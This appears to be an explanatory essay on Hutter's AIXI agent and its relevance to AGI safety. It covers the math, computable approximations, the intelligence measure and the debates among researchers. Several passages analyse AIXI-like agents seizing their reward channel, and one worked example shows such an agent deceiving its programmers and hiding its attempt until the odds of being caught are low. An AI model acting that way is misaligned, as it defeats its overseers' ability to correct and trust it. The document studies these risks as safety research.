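# Is AIXI relevant to artificial general intelligence built in other ways?

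## What is AIXI, and what makes an agent AIXI-like?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, one that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings, learns from experience how they work, and picks its actions to collect as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for the probability distribution at its core. No computer can run AIXI, and its main use is to state the problem that AI researchers are trying to solve. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, observed that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not produce a program that drives a car, because nobody had written down exactly what that program was supposed to do. He proposed AIXI as an exact statement of what an AI should achieve.

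People who study the risks of advanced AI have often used AIXI, or agents like it, as a stand-in for machines that did not exist yet. How far their reasoning applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human breadth of competence) depends on what such a system would have in common with AIXI.

### Agents, environments and rewards

In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and its environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image or a board position) and a numerical reward. The record of all actions and percepts so far is the history. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after each possible history. An environment is a rule that specifies which percept follows each history and action, perhaps with some chance involved. Hutter pictures the two as computers, each writing on a tape that the other reads and each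 with a private work tape.

Most textbooks on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) assume that the latest observation, or some compact "state", holds everything relevant. Hutter does not make this assumption, and in his setting an action in cycle 3 may bring reward only in cycle 3,000.

The agent aims to maximise its total reward over its lifetime. This would be conceptually trivial if it already knew its environment, as Hutter says. With a finite lifetime and finitely many actions and percepts, there are only finitely many ways to behave, so one could in principle calculate how well each would do and choose the best. The interesting case is an agent that does not know its environment and has to form beliefs about it. For this, Hutter used a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff had published in 1964.

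### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's theory needs a measure of simplicity. The measure is defined relative to a universal computer, an idealised machine that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this machine print the string. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself. Choosing a different universal computer changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one machine's language into the other's.

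Now feed the machine random coin flips in place of a program. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves its chances. The universal prior of a string x is the probability that the output of this random program starts with x:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the machine, ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and the sum runs over every program that fits the data, meaning its output begins with x. Shorter programs count for more in the sum.

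Solomonoff induction is prediction with this prior. As data arrive, programs whose output contradicts the data are eliminated, the rest keep their relative weights, and the forecast for the next symbol is the weighted average of their predictions. The case for this method rests on a theorem about data (a string of bits) drawn from a computable probability distribution μ that the predictor does not know. The expected squared difference between the predictor's probability and the true one, summed over the infinite future, is at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$, where K(μ) is the complexity of μ. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this bound is about 347. Because the total is finite over infinitely many predictions, the difference must approach zero. The theorem's only assumption about the world is that the source of the data is computable.

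### The AIXI equation

Hutter's step was to let the programs take the agent's actions as input. A hypothesis about the world is then a program q that reads actions and prints percepts. In the notation of Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, the action that AIXI takes in cycle t is

$$a_t^*=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

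where a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and m is how many cycles ahead the agent looks. It reads most easily from the right.

- The last sum collects every program that, given the agent's actions, prints exactly the percepts in question: those the agent has really had, followed by one imagined continuation. Each such program adds $2^{-\ell(q)}$. A program that gets the past wrong contributes nothing, and this is all the learning there is.
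- The square bracket is the total reward along that imagined continuation.
- The alternating "max" and "sum" signs work through the possible futures. Where the environment moves, the formula averages over percepts by their weight. Where the agent will move, the formula takes the best action, on the assumption that the agent will go on choosing well.
- "arg max" on the far left returns the action at the top of this tree with the highest value. The agent performs that one action, receives a percept, and does the whole calculation again.

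To see how the formula works, suppose that only two programs fit the history so far, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after dividing by their sum. (Hutter's formula omits this step because dividing everything by the same number cannot change which action has the highest value.) The agent can go left or right and looks one cycle ahead. Both programs predict a reward of 0.5 for going left. For going right, the 3-bit program predicts 1 and the 5-bit program predicts 0. So left is worth 0.5, right is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and the agent goes right. If the reward turns out to be 0, the 3-bit program is ruled out because it predicted 1. The 5-bit program then has all the weight, and since it predicts 0.5 for left and 0 for right, the agent goes left from then on.

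Swapping the two lengths gives the program in which going right is rewarded a weight of only 0.2. An agent that looks one cycle ahead then goes left and never learns whether right is better. An agent that looks n cycles ahead can consider trying right once and then settling on whichever action proved better. The expected reward for this is 0.2n + 0.8 × 0.5 × (n − 1), or 0.6n − 0.4, compared with 0.5n for always going left. With five or more cycles to go, the agent therefore tries right, even though it thinks right probably yields nothing. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter (2026), stresses that AIXI has no separate drive to explore. It explores only when it expects to gain more reward from the information than it loses by exploring.

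In the real definition infinitely many programs fit any history, but the arithmetic is of the same kind.

Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is ideal on average, though it does not earn the most reward in every environment. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior (the same average that defines Legg-Hutter intelligence). The claim therefore depends on the prior, and there are many universal priors, since each universal computer comes with its own. For pure prediction, the effect of this choice fades as data accumulate. For an agent it may persist, because an agent gets no data about actions it never tries. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that with a badly chosen universal prior AIXI never comes to act optimally, and that for any policy that does not do too poorly in the true environment,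 some prior makes AIXI follow that policy forever, even where better ones exist.

### Why AIXI cannot run, and two versions that can

Evaluating the last sum in the equation requires finding every program that reproduces the history. Running each program cannot always identify them, because some programs run forever without printing the next percept, and Alan Turing's result on the halting problem rules out any general procedure for telling these apart from programs that are merely slow. At any moment, a short program may still be running that would greatly change all the weights if it finished. Perrier (2025), in *Quantum AIXI*, traces the incomputability to the same two sources, Kolmogorov complexity and the sum over all machines. One can approach AIXI's choice by computing for longer, but one can never know that the current answer is right.

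Hutter's own remedy is AIXItl, which limits computing time per cycle to t and program length to l. It chooses among policies instead of summing over environments. Each candidate program outputs an action and a rating, which is its estimate of future reward if it stays in control. To keep out inflated ratings, AIXItl admits a candidate only if there is a formal proof that its rating never exceeds its true expected reward under the universal prior. Before the first cycle, AIXItl goes through every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps the programs of length at most l that these proofs certify. In each cycle, it runs every remaining candidate for at most t steps, gives a rating of zero to any that has not finished, and takes the action with the highest rating.

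Hutter proves that AIXItl does at least as well, measured by these ratings, as any candidate within the limits that has such a proof. The computation time per cycle is of the order of $t\cdot 2^{l}$. Even if l is 100 bits, which is far too short for a program of any interest, choosing a single action takes about 10³⁰ runs, and the search through the proofs takes a good deal more computation. He also concedes that a program might act very well but take unreasonably long to justify its ratings, in which case AIXItl would pass it over.

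Veness and colleagues produced the first version of AIXI practical enough to use on a real computer. They split the equation into planning (the maxima and sums over futures) and learning (the sum over programs), and approximated both. For planning they used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some hundreds of possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. For learning they replaced the set of all programs with a set of context trees, simple predictors that guess the next bit from the last few dozen. This version still prefers simplicity, since simpler trees get more weight, but it is no longer universal because it doesn't consider all programs.

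The agent faced nine problems without being told the rules of any: several small mazes, a puzzle about a tiger behind one of two doors, a harder variant of that puzzle, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a slight bias, tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random, Kuhn poker (a three-card game in which bluffing matters) and a version of Pacman. On everything but Pacman, the agent came close to the best possible play on an ordinary workstation, given enough experience. It often needed a lot. Tic-tac-toe took half a million cycles and about four seconds of search per move, and Kuhn poker took five million cycles. In Pacman, the agent could sense only the walls next to it, ghosts and food in its direct line of sight, the smell of nearby food and whether a power pill was in effect. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating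 a power pill.

Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect this agent to cope with real images or sound, because context trees would need prohibitive amounts of experience. They also had to add exploration by hand, as random moves that became rarer over time. Their agent looked only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, depending on the problem, which seldom leaves enough time to benefit from new information. In the left-or-right example with the lengths swapped, an agent that looks three cycles ahead never tries right.

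### Five features

"AIXI-like" has no agreed meaning, and arguments about whether future systems will be AIXI-like tend to run several properties together. Five are worth separating.

1. A learned predictive model: something in the agent that predicts the consequences of its actions and that improves with experience. In AIXI this is the weighted mixture of programs.
2. Explicit planning: the agent chooses by working through possible futures and comparing them.
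3. A fixed separate objective: what the agent maximises stands apart from what it believes, and learning changes only the beliefs.
4. A prior over all computable environments, so that the agent rules out no computable world in advance.
5. A strict boundary between agent and world: actions go out, percepts come in, and nothing in the world can read or alter the agent's own computation. (No physical machine is really like this.)

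An agent with most of these features is AIXI-like. The Monte Carlo agent has all of them except the fourth. A traditional chess program plans and has a fixed objective, but a programmer wrote its model of the game as a set of rules. AIXItl keeps the objective and the boundary, but the universal prior enters only through what the proofs must establish, and AIXItl has no predictive model and does no planning unless the winning candidate does. So AIXItl, one of AIXI's closest computable relatives judging by its guarantee, need not work much like AIXI internally. This seems a good reason for caution when inferring a machine's internal workings from how well it performs.

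Critics have also objected to separate features of AIXI. Perrier's survey of two decades of objections includes criticisms of the boundary between agent and environment, the prior, and the neglect of limited resources. An objection to one of these features may not apply to the others.

### Reward, utility, and two senses of having a utility function

The third feature involves reward, which is often confused with utility. Hutter's 2003 paper calls the sum of coming rewards the agent's "future utility", and many writers since have used the two words interchangeably. A reward is a number that the agent receives from outside, as part of the percept. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected number. AIXI's utility function is the total of the rewards it receives, but many other utility functions are possible.

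Wyeth and Hutter (2025) remove the restriction in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* by letting the agent maximise any function of the interaction history that meets a continuity condition. Such an agent would need no reward channel. It could value surprising observations for their own sake, as Laurent Orseau's "knowledge-seeking agents" do.

The generalisation also makes explicit a choice that was implicit in the reward sum, which is how to value the end of an interaction. Some programs in the mixture eventually stop printing percepts. This can be read as the agent's death, though Wyeth and Hutter think it just as natural to read it as ignorance about what comes next. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. The other gives a reward of 2 if the interaction survives the attempt, which it does half the time, and otherwise everything ends. If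 rewards in cycle t are weighted by $2^{-t}$, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, provided that whatever comes after the end counts as zero. A different utility function could score an ending above zero or far below it, so someone has to choose the score. Even in this general form, the utility function depends only on what the agent does and perceives, not on the state of the world behind the percepts.

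A second distinction is between containing a utility function and behaving in a way that a utility function can describe. Two tic-tac-toe players might always make the same moves, though one is a planner with scores in its code for a win, a draw and a loss, and the other is a table that lists a move for every position. An onlooker could describe both as maximising the same utility function, and would predict both equally well. But if someone swapped the planner's scores for winning and losing, it would start trying to lose without any other change. The table contains no scores, so someone would have to rewrite its entries one by one to make it lose.

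Descriptions of this second kind are also very easy to produce. Any behaviour maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent acts in just that way and 0 to all others. So the statement that a system has a utility function may be a substantial claim about its parts, or it may have almost no content.

### How language-model agents come about

The AI systems in wide use today were not developed from AIXI, and they are built quite differently. Developers start with a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous amounts of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The result is a general predictor of text. Developers then apply reinforcement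 learning. The model attempts tasks such as answering a question, proving a theorem or repairing a piece of software, an automatic check or another model scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wyeth and Hutter describe next-token prediction as the primary way of training frontier systems, with reinforcement learning still playing an important role. To make an agent, developers place the trained model in a loop with tools. The model writes its reasoning and a command, the surrounding software executes the command, and the model receives the result as more text.

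AIXI receives a reward in every cycle and plans to get more of it. A language model's reward mainly changes its parameters during training, and there is normally no reward signal once the model is in use. No programmer wrote an objective, a routine for comparing possible futures, or a prior over all computable worlds into the model. Training may have produced something that functions as an objective or as such a routine, but unlike the Monte Carlo agent's code, the model's code doesn't show whether it did. Genewein and colleagues suggest that following AIXI's recipe would mean adding explicit planning on top of the trained predictor. They consider it an open question how far the software around today's models supplies that planning, and how far models learn to make decisions implicitly during reinforcement learning.

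## Why study an agent that nobody can build?

Nobody can run AIXI, and today's leading AI systems did not come from its equation, but researchers still prove theorems about it. When they say that AIXI is relevant to future machines, they may be making any of four claims, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

### Blueprint, limit, minimal model or contrast

The boldest claim is that AIXI is a blueprint for general intelligence, which we could build by approximating its equation. Veness and colleagues tried this on a small scale with their Monte Carlo agent. A startup called Q Labs wants to create AIXI outright, according to the discussion under *Announcing AIXI Labs* (2026), the founding statement of a safety research group. The claim fails if approximations of AIXI stay weak while systems built in other ways become general, which is roughly what has happened so far.

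There is also a mathematical obstacle to building AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not even limit computable, which means that no program is guaranteed to eventually settle on the action AIXI would take, even if it can run forever and revise its answer any number of times. They also found a limit-computable version whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of the best possible, which makes the obstacle less serious. The enormous amount of computation needed for anything close to AIXI is a bigger problem.

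AIXI might instead be a limit that machines approach as they become more capable, whatever their designers intended. The founders of AIXI Labs believe this about agents that keep learning from reward over long periods, though they say that the claim needs more rigour and that they don't know how close such agents would get to AIXI. Systems that kept becoming more generally capable without acquiring more of AIXI's features would refute the claim.

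One can also argue, without predicting anything about machines, that AIXI is the simplest model in which anyone can state the safety problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere of physics lessons in his entry *AIXI* for the reference site Arbital. The sphere is unrealistic, but a student who can't picture it won't understand the harder cases. This claim would be wrong if a simpler model posed the same problems, or if AIXI left out an essential part of the safety problem.

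MIRI's researchers mostly used AIXI as a contrast, a theory whose failures show what a better one needs. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) write in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that AIXI captures a large part of the problem of acting in an arbitrarily complex environment, but they also list what it misses. AIXI stands outside its world, unlike any real machine, and it scores futures by what it will observe, whereas people usually want something to happen in the world itself. AIXI would no longer be useful for this purpose if small repairs removed the failures, or if the failures never affected real machines.

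### Exploratory engineering

In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in September 2014, Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of MIRI, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard made an early defence of AIXI as a safety model, while conceding that it might be a poor blueprint. They argued that engineers could test a system or prove things about it only after it existed. To learn about the hazards of machines further off, researchers would have to reason from the mathematical structure of whole classes of agents, such as all those that maximise a reward from their environment.

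They took the term "exploratory engineering" from Eric Drexler, who used it for the study of what physical law permits but nobody can yet make. Richard Feynman argued in 1959 that physics allows the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to be written on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed a Bible on a smaller area. Alan Turing described what mechanical computers could and could not do several years before anyone built one.

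Muehlhauser and Hibbard admit that they are stretching the term, because AIXI-like agents may never lead to a useful design. In case they don't, the two cite a different precedent. In 1973 Butler Lampson used theoretical models to identify the "confinement problem" of how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on, and security researchers then took it up. Because AIXI itself is uncomputable, Muehlhauser and Hibbard base their argument on finite variants. In their view, these variants resemble future machines because both have to explore and learn models of the world. They thought the systems of 2014 used a model that programmers had supplied, or at most tuned its parameters.

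The precedents from physics seem stronger than the case they are meant to support. The law of gravity limits every rocket, whatever its design or fuel, but a theorem about AIXI-like agents applies only to machines that satisfy its assumptions, and learning a model of the world is just one of these. The results that Muehlhauser and Hibbard go on to report mostly concern agents that also choose their actions to maximise reward. Language models have learned a great deal about the world, so they have the property that the article singled out, but a system can have that property without maximising reward.

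### Unbounded analysis

Yudkowsky had a more general reason for starting with agents that need impossible amounts of computing power. His essay *Unbounded analysis* illustrates it with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued, correctly, that a famous chess-playing automaton, the Mechanical Turk, had a person hidden inside. But one of his arguments was that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, and no move in chess does. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. No computer could finish the search, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. But Shannon already understood, as Poe had not, what a machine would have to do to play chess. Yudkowsky concludes that people who can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited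 computing power are confused about the problem itself.

He gives three more reasons to study AIXI. First, it is defined exactly, so once critics noticed that it would try to take over the source of its rewards, nobody could answer that they had meant something else. Second, more capable programs may be less idiosyncratic. Early chess programs had odd habits that came from their particular algorithms, while modern ones, to a human onlooker, just play good moves. Third, the AI programs of the time were too limited to show the behaviour that worried him. A commenter on the essay notes that this last point is a decade old and no longer safe to assert.

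In *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares (2015) applied the same test to a toy goal, which is to use a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. AIXI's method does not tell you what to program. Its hypotheses are opaque programs, so the agent can run each one to predict the reward a plan will bring, but it can't look inside for the carbon atoms. If the rewards come from a breakable box, the best plan is very likely to break it open and rig the score. Brute force therefore solves the problem of getting a high score without showing how to get diamond.

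Soares did not expect anyone to run such algorithms, and he said DeepMind was not trying to implement AIXI. But he thought the theory had mattered to the company. He said its founders saw four signs that the time had come to work on AGI. One was the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which described how to solve any reinforcement learning problem in principle.

Yudkowsky himself describes ways that unbounded analysis can go wrong. Nobody can run the program, so mistakes survive longer. The idealisation may also remove the problem that needed explaining. Suppose the question is how an agent could justifiably trust a successor it has designed. If the agent can simulate the successor exactly, the question no longer arises, but only because the agent is larger than its successor. The interesting case is a successor at least as powerful as its designer.

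### The engineers' objection

Critics with an engineering outlook reject the analogy between AIXI and Shannon's ideal chess program. Deep Blue searched part of the tree that Shannon's program would have searched in full, but these critics say the best AI systems are not cut-down versions of AIXI in the same way. Proving more results about AIXI therefore won't necessarily help us understand those systems. One critic imagined engineers with a dangerous machine asking safety experts for help, only to learn that the experts had nothing to offer for finite systems.

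In the discussion under *MIRI's Approach*, Jacob Cannell argued that assuming unlimited computing power may point research in the wrong direction. He compared modern AI to computer graphics, where everything is an approximation and people judge a new technique by trying it. Someone who has to simulate an infinite universe and imagines an infinite computer will think about simulating all of it. The practical answer, which some video games use, is a method whose computing requirements do not depend on the size of the world, and extra computing power does not help researchers find it. Another participant suspected that the diamond puzzle was partly an artefact of AIXI, because an agent with a single true model of the world has to locate carbon atoms in that model, while a limited machine keeps several models at different levels of detail and switches between them.

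Soares replied that messy methods have looked unavoidable before, until somebody found the missing theory. His example was the "expert systems" of the 1970s, which reasoned with many hand-written rules. Judea Pearl and others later developed graphical models of probability, which replaced a whole class of them. Cannell answered that this had happened in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that hand-written rules dominated most others for decades, until neural networks began to replace them.

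Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AGI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to explain the algorithm, but he mentioned the possibility that the programmer wouldn't know either, because the AGI was just a big neural net after a long training run. Eleven years later, the second answer is much closer to the truth. This counts heavily against AIXI as a blueprint, and against the idea that people would need a theory of world models before they could build systems that have them. It counts less against Soares's main claim, which was about safety. He granted that trial and error could produce useful machines, but denied that it could justify enough confidence in a machine smarter than the people testing it.

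### What a theorem about AIXI can establish

A theorem about an ideal agent is most useful as a counterexample. Muehlhauser and Hibbard's main example is a 2011 result by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who analysed classes of AIXI-like agents and showed that several kinds would maximise their reward by taking direct control of their own inputs. The article compares them to rats in 1950s experiments that kept pressing a lever wired to their brains' reward circuitry and stopped eating. One such counterexample is enough to refute the claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine would see what its designers meant the reward to encourage and do that, because these agents are not short of intelligence and nothing in them malfunctions. The result shows that the danger is possible, but not how likely it is in a machine that someone will actually build.

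AIXI can also show that a safety method fails for a reason that more computing power would not fix. For example, one proposal is to punish an agent whenever it tries to seize control of its reward. Soares and Fallenstein, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argue that this would only encourage the agent to deceive and placate its programmers until it could succeed.

Suppose AIXI has 1,000 cycles left and earns 1 per cycle for honest work, but would earn 10 per cycle if it controlled its reward. If the programmers catch it trying to take control, it ends up with −5,000. If the probability of being caught is p, the attempt's expected reward is 10,000 − 15,000p, which beats the 1,000 from honest work whenever p is below 0.6. With a penalty ten times as large, the threshold drops to 0.15. A harsher penalty therefore makes the agent wait for a better opportunity and gives it more reason to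 hide the attempt. A real system might still respond well to such penalties, perhaps because it can't plan that far ahead, or because the penalties in training changed its goals. But anyone who relies on the method then has to say which difference from AIXI makes it work.

Favourable results need the same care. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) presents BoMAI, a relative of AIXI designed not to seek power in the outside world. BoMAI is also intractable, and the paper offers only the hope that BoMAI's safety features will carry over to tractable systems, given proper analysis.

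We can't infer from AIXI alone how every capable machine will behave. The claim that AIXI would seize its reward channel doesn't imply that any superintelligence would seize whatever rewards it. Ring and Orseau found some types of agent related to AIXI that wouldn't. Hibbard showed in 2012 that an agent can avoid this behaviour if it has some foreknowledge of its environment and maximises a utility function, defined on its own model of the world, instead of a reward. A conclusion about all capable machines needs another premise, for example that training turns them into reward maximisers, or that growing capability makes them converge on AIXI.

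### From rebuttals to a modest stance

LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* records an early part of the dispute. Admirers had praised AIXI as an optimal mathematical solution to AGI, and Yudkowsky replied that its reliance on Solomonoff induction makes it unsuitable for real agents, which are part of the world they learn about. MIRI's researchers then looked for a different theory, and interest in AIXI later faded. Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on general utility functions, thinks some of the last major progress came in Jan Leike's doctoral work in the 2010s.

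Wyeth tried to reverse this. His series *AIXI Agent foundations* proposed the theory of AIXI as a central paradigm for agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. He expected that researchers could repair many of AIXI's alleged limitations within the theory, and that others would not arise in practice. In one instalment he promised "rebuttals" of nearly all criticisms, but he later called this a drastic overstatement and changed the word to "responses". He came to think that many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough, and that where AIXI fails as a model of superintelligence, it is worth proving exactly how.

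In July 2026 Wyeth and colleagues founded AIXI Labs to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence is dangerous and to develop safeguards. The founders suspect that powerful agents converge on AIXI, but *Announcing AIXI Labs* does not base the project entirely on this. Wyeth provisionally takes what he calls the "modest stance" that AIXI contains the problems of aligning a superintelligence and that no simpler model does.

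The argument for studying AIXI depends on traps, which are mistakes that nobody can undo. According to the founders, the central question is how to teach an agent to act competently on people's behalf without the agent corrupting the teaching. Textbook reinforcement learning assumes there are no traps, so its agents can try everything and learn from the results. When there are traps, an agent has to generalise from safe experience to dangers it has never met. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, including those with traps, so the problem at least arises in its setting. The founders would prefer to study efficient algorithms with proofs for such environments, but they know of none. Deep learning relies on learned heuristics for problems that are intractable in the worst case, and they think a safety theory that required provably efficient algorithms would have to replace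 deep learning.

A commenter on the announcement objected that AIXI solves a different problem from the one advanced AI has to solve. In practice, people use reward as a signal to try to get the behaviour they want, and developers keep to methods under which the signal works tolerably well. In AIXI's setting, the reward is itself the goal. The commenter would start instead from an "assistance game", in which the agent has to work out what a person wants and help bring it about. This is a serious objection to the modest stance, because the supposedly minimal model lacks an essential part of the problem. AIXI could still show what goes wrong when an agent treats the signal as the goal, but that is closer to using it as a contrast than as a minimal model.

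Wyeth has changed his mind about language models as well. He writes that his earlier view of their limitations has not, on the whole, led to correct predictions. In the discussion under the announcement, the lab described language models as the best known approximation of AIXI. That claim is much bolder than the modest stance and needs evidence about how those models work.

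## Do more capable systems have to become more like AIXI?

The founders of AIXI Labs suspect that powerful agents converge on AIXI even if nobody intends it. The intuition is that if AIXI is the best possible agent, a machine that keeps improving must be getting closer to it, just as strong chess programs by different programmers usually agree on the best move. To assess this, we need a way to compare agents, and Hutter helped devise one that ranks AIXI highest.

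### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a numerical measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Everitt, Lea and Hutter, in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, give the idea in words: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To get a number, imagine placing the agent in every computable environment, recording its expected reward in each on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaging the results with more weight on the simpler environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write this as

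$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,V_\nu^{\pi}$$

where π is the agent's policy, ν is an environment, $V_\nu^{\pi}$ is the reward that the policy can expect there (with later rewards counting for less), and $w_\nu$ is the environment's weight under a universal prior, for example $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

Suppose there were only three environments, with the simplest weighted 1/2 and the other two weighted 1/4 each. A specialist that earns 1 in the simplest and nothing in the other two scores 0.5. An all-rounder that earns 0.4 in each scores 0.4. With equal weights, the specialist would score 0.33 and the all-rounder would still score 0.4, so which agent counts as more intelligent can depend on the weights.

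AIXI ranks first on the measure because of how Legg and Hutter built it. If someone picks an environment at random, using the weights as odds, and drops the agent into it without saying which one it is, the agent's expected reward is the sum above. AIXI maximises this quantity by definition, because the mixture of programs in its equation is the same weighted set of environments, so no agent can score higher. The two match because *Universal Intelligence* derives the measure from an ordering of agents in Hutter's theory of AIXI.

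So we learn nothing new about intelligence from the statement that AIXI is the most intelligent agent. We still need a reason to think the measure captures something we care about. Everitt and colleagues argue that it captures what matters for control, because if two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the one with the much higher score will typically get its way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to performance across many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor (preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data) to justify the weights. This objection matters for AIXI in particular, because a different agent would come first if the weights were different. In practice, any test also has to approximate the score, because one can compute it only in the limit, as Legg and Veness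 (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

### AIXI as the end of a line

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues use the measure to place machine intelligence on a continuum. Human-level AGI, which they take to be roughly the median person's level on most cognitive tasks, is one region of it, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) lies well beyond. By their rough standard, an ASI would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. AIXI is the endpoint, which real machines can approach only from below.

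They say they don't use the score literally, and they add some cautions about comparing AIXI with existing systems. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training algorithm together. Anyone comparing AIXI with a finished model should first give AIXI the same training data. A specialised system may still do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, because AIXI is certain to win only eventually, as the set of tasks widens towards everything computable. Narrowing the measure to tasks that people care about would invalidate many of the guarantees that make AIXI the endpoint.

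Genewein and colleagues also concede several gaps in the theory. Brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains. AIXI considers only computable worlds but is not computable, so no world it considers can contain it or another AIXI. They credit *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* with an extension that addresses this, but the agent in that theory predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, so it is a different agent from AIXI. The choice of universal computer may matter in practice. An average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in ours. Finally, they acknowledge that the theory of AIXI has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that developers may build superintelligence before anyone has connected the two.

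A correct upper limit on performance may reveal little about how the systems below it work. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a combustion engine. The comparison also suggests why the continuum is weak evidence for convergence. Diesel engines and steam turbines have both moved closer to the maximum efficiency that thermodynamics sets for heat engines, but their designs remain different.

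### Scores and designs

Leike and Hutter prove that a high score doesn't require any particular design. For any agent, including AIXI, some computable policy comes as close as you like to its score. In AIXI's case, the policy can follow a table of what AIXI would do after every possible history for the first k steps. It can do anything afterwards, because later rewards count for less and hardly affect the score if k is large enough. If each reward counts half as much as the one before and there are two possible percepts, 20 steps are enough to come within a millionth of AIXI's score. The table then has about a million entries, and it contains no plans, objective or simplicity prior.

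Nobody could fill in this table, because there is no general way to compute what AIXI would do. The table would also be enormous. If each reward counts 99% as much as the one before, coming within one percentage point of AIXI's score takes 459 steps and about 10¹³⁸ table entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A machine of feasible size needs a more compact method. Someone who believes in convergence could argue that every sufficiently compact method resembles AIXI, but that would be a claim about machines with limited memory and time, and the Legg-Hutter score doesn't account for either limit.

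The score depends very little on how an agent behaves in any one complicated world. An environment whose shortest description takes 1,000 bits adds at most $2^{-1000}$ to the total, however well the agent does there. Our world presumably takes many bits to describe, at least if we include the details a working machine has to deal with. An agent that does well on average over all environments will often do well in ours, because some of the same skills help in both, but a near-perfect score does not guarantee it.

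### When the prior is bad

AIXI's place at the top also depends on the agent and the measure using the same universal prior. Leike and Hutter show what can happen if they don't.

Suppose that doing nothing gives a reward of 0.1 per step. The agent's prior assigns 99% probability to a world in which acting even once brings zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell, and 1% to a world in which acting gives a reward of 1 per step. The expected reward from acting is then 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 per step, a tenth of the reward for doing nothing, so the agent does nothing. While it does nothing, both hypotheses predict the same percepts, so its experience never changes these probabilities. If acting would in fact give a reward of 1 per step, the agent will get a tenth of the reward it could have had for as long as it exists.

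A longer horizon does not help here. In the earlier example of an agent that could go left or right, a long enough horizon made it worth trying right once, because the agent could always go back. Here the agent loses everything after one attempt if it is in the bad world. Over n steps, acting is worth 0.01n and doing nothing is worth 0.1n, so doing nothing is worth ten times as much however long the horizon is.

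The same construction works for any policy that a computer can carry out. It adds one environment to an ordinary universal mixture of environments. The added environment behaves just like the mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward for ever once the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter call a prior that puts most of its weight on this environment "dogmatic". They prove that AIXI with such a prior sticks to the policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a threshold, which can be set as low as one likes. With a threshold of 0.01, the agent puts about 99% of its belief in the added environment and 1% in the ordinary mixture, as in the example. Below the threshold, the agent has so little to lose that it might try something else.

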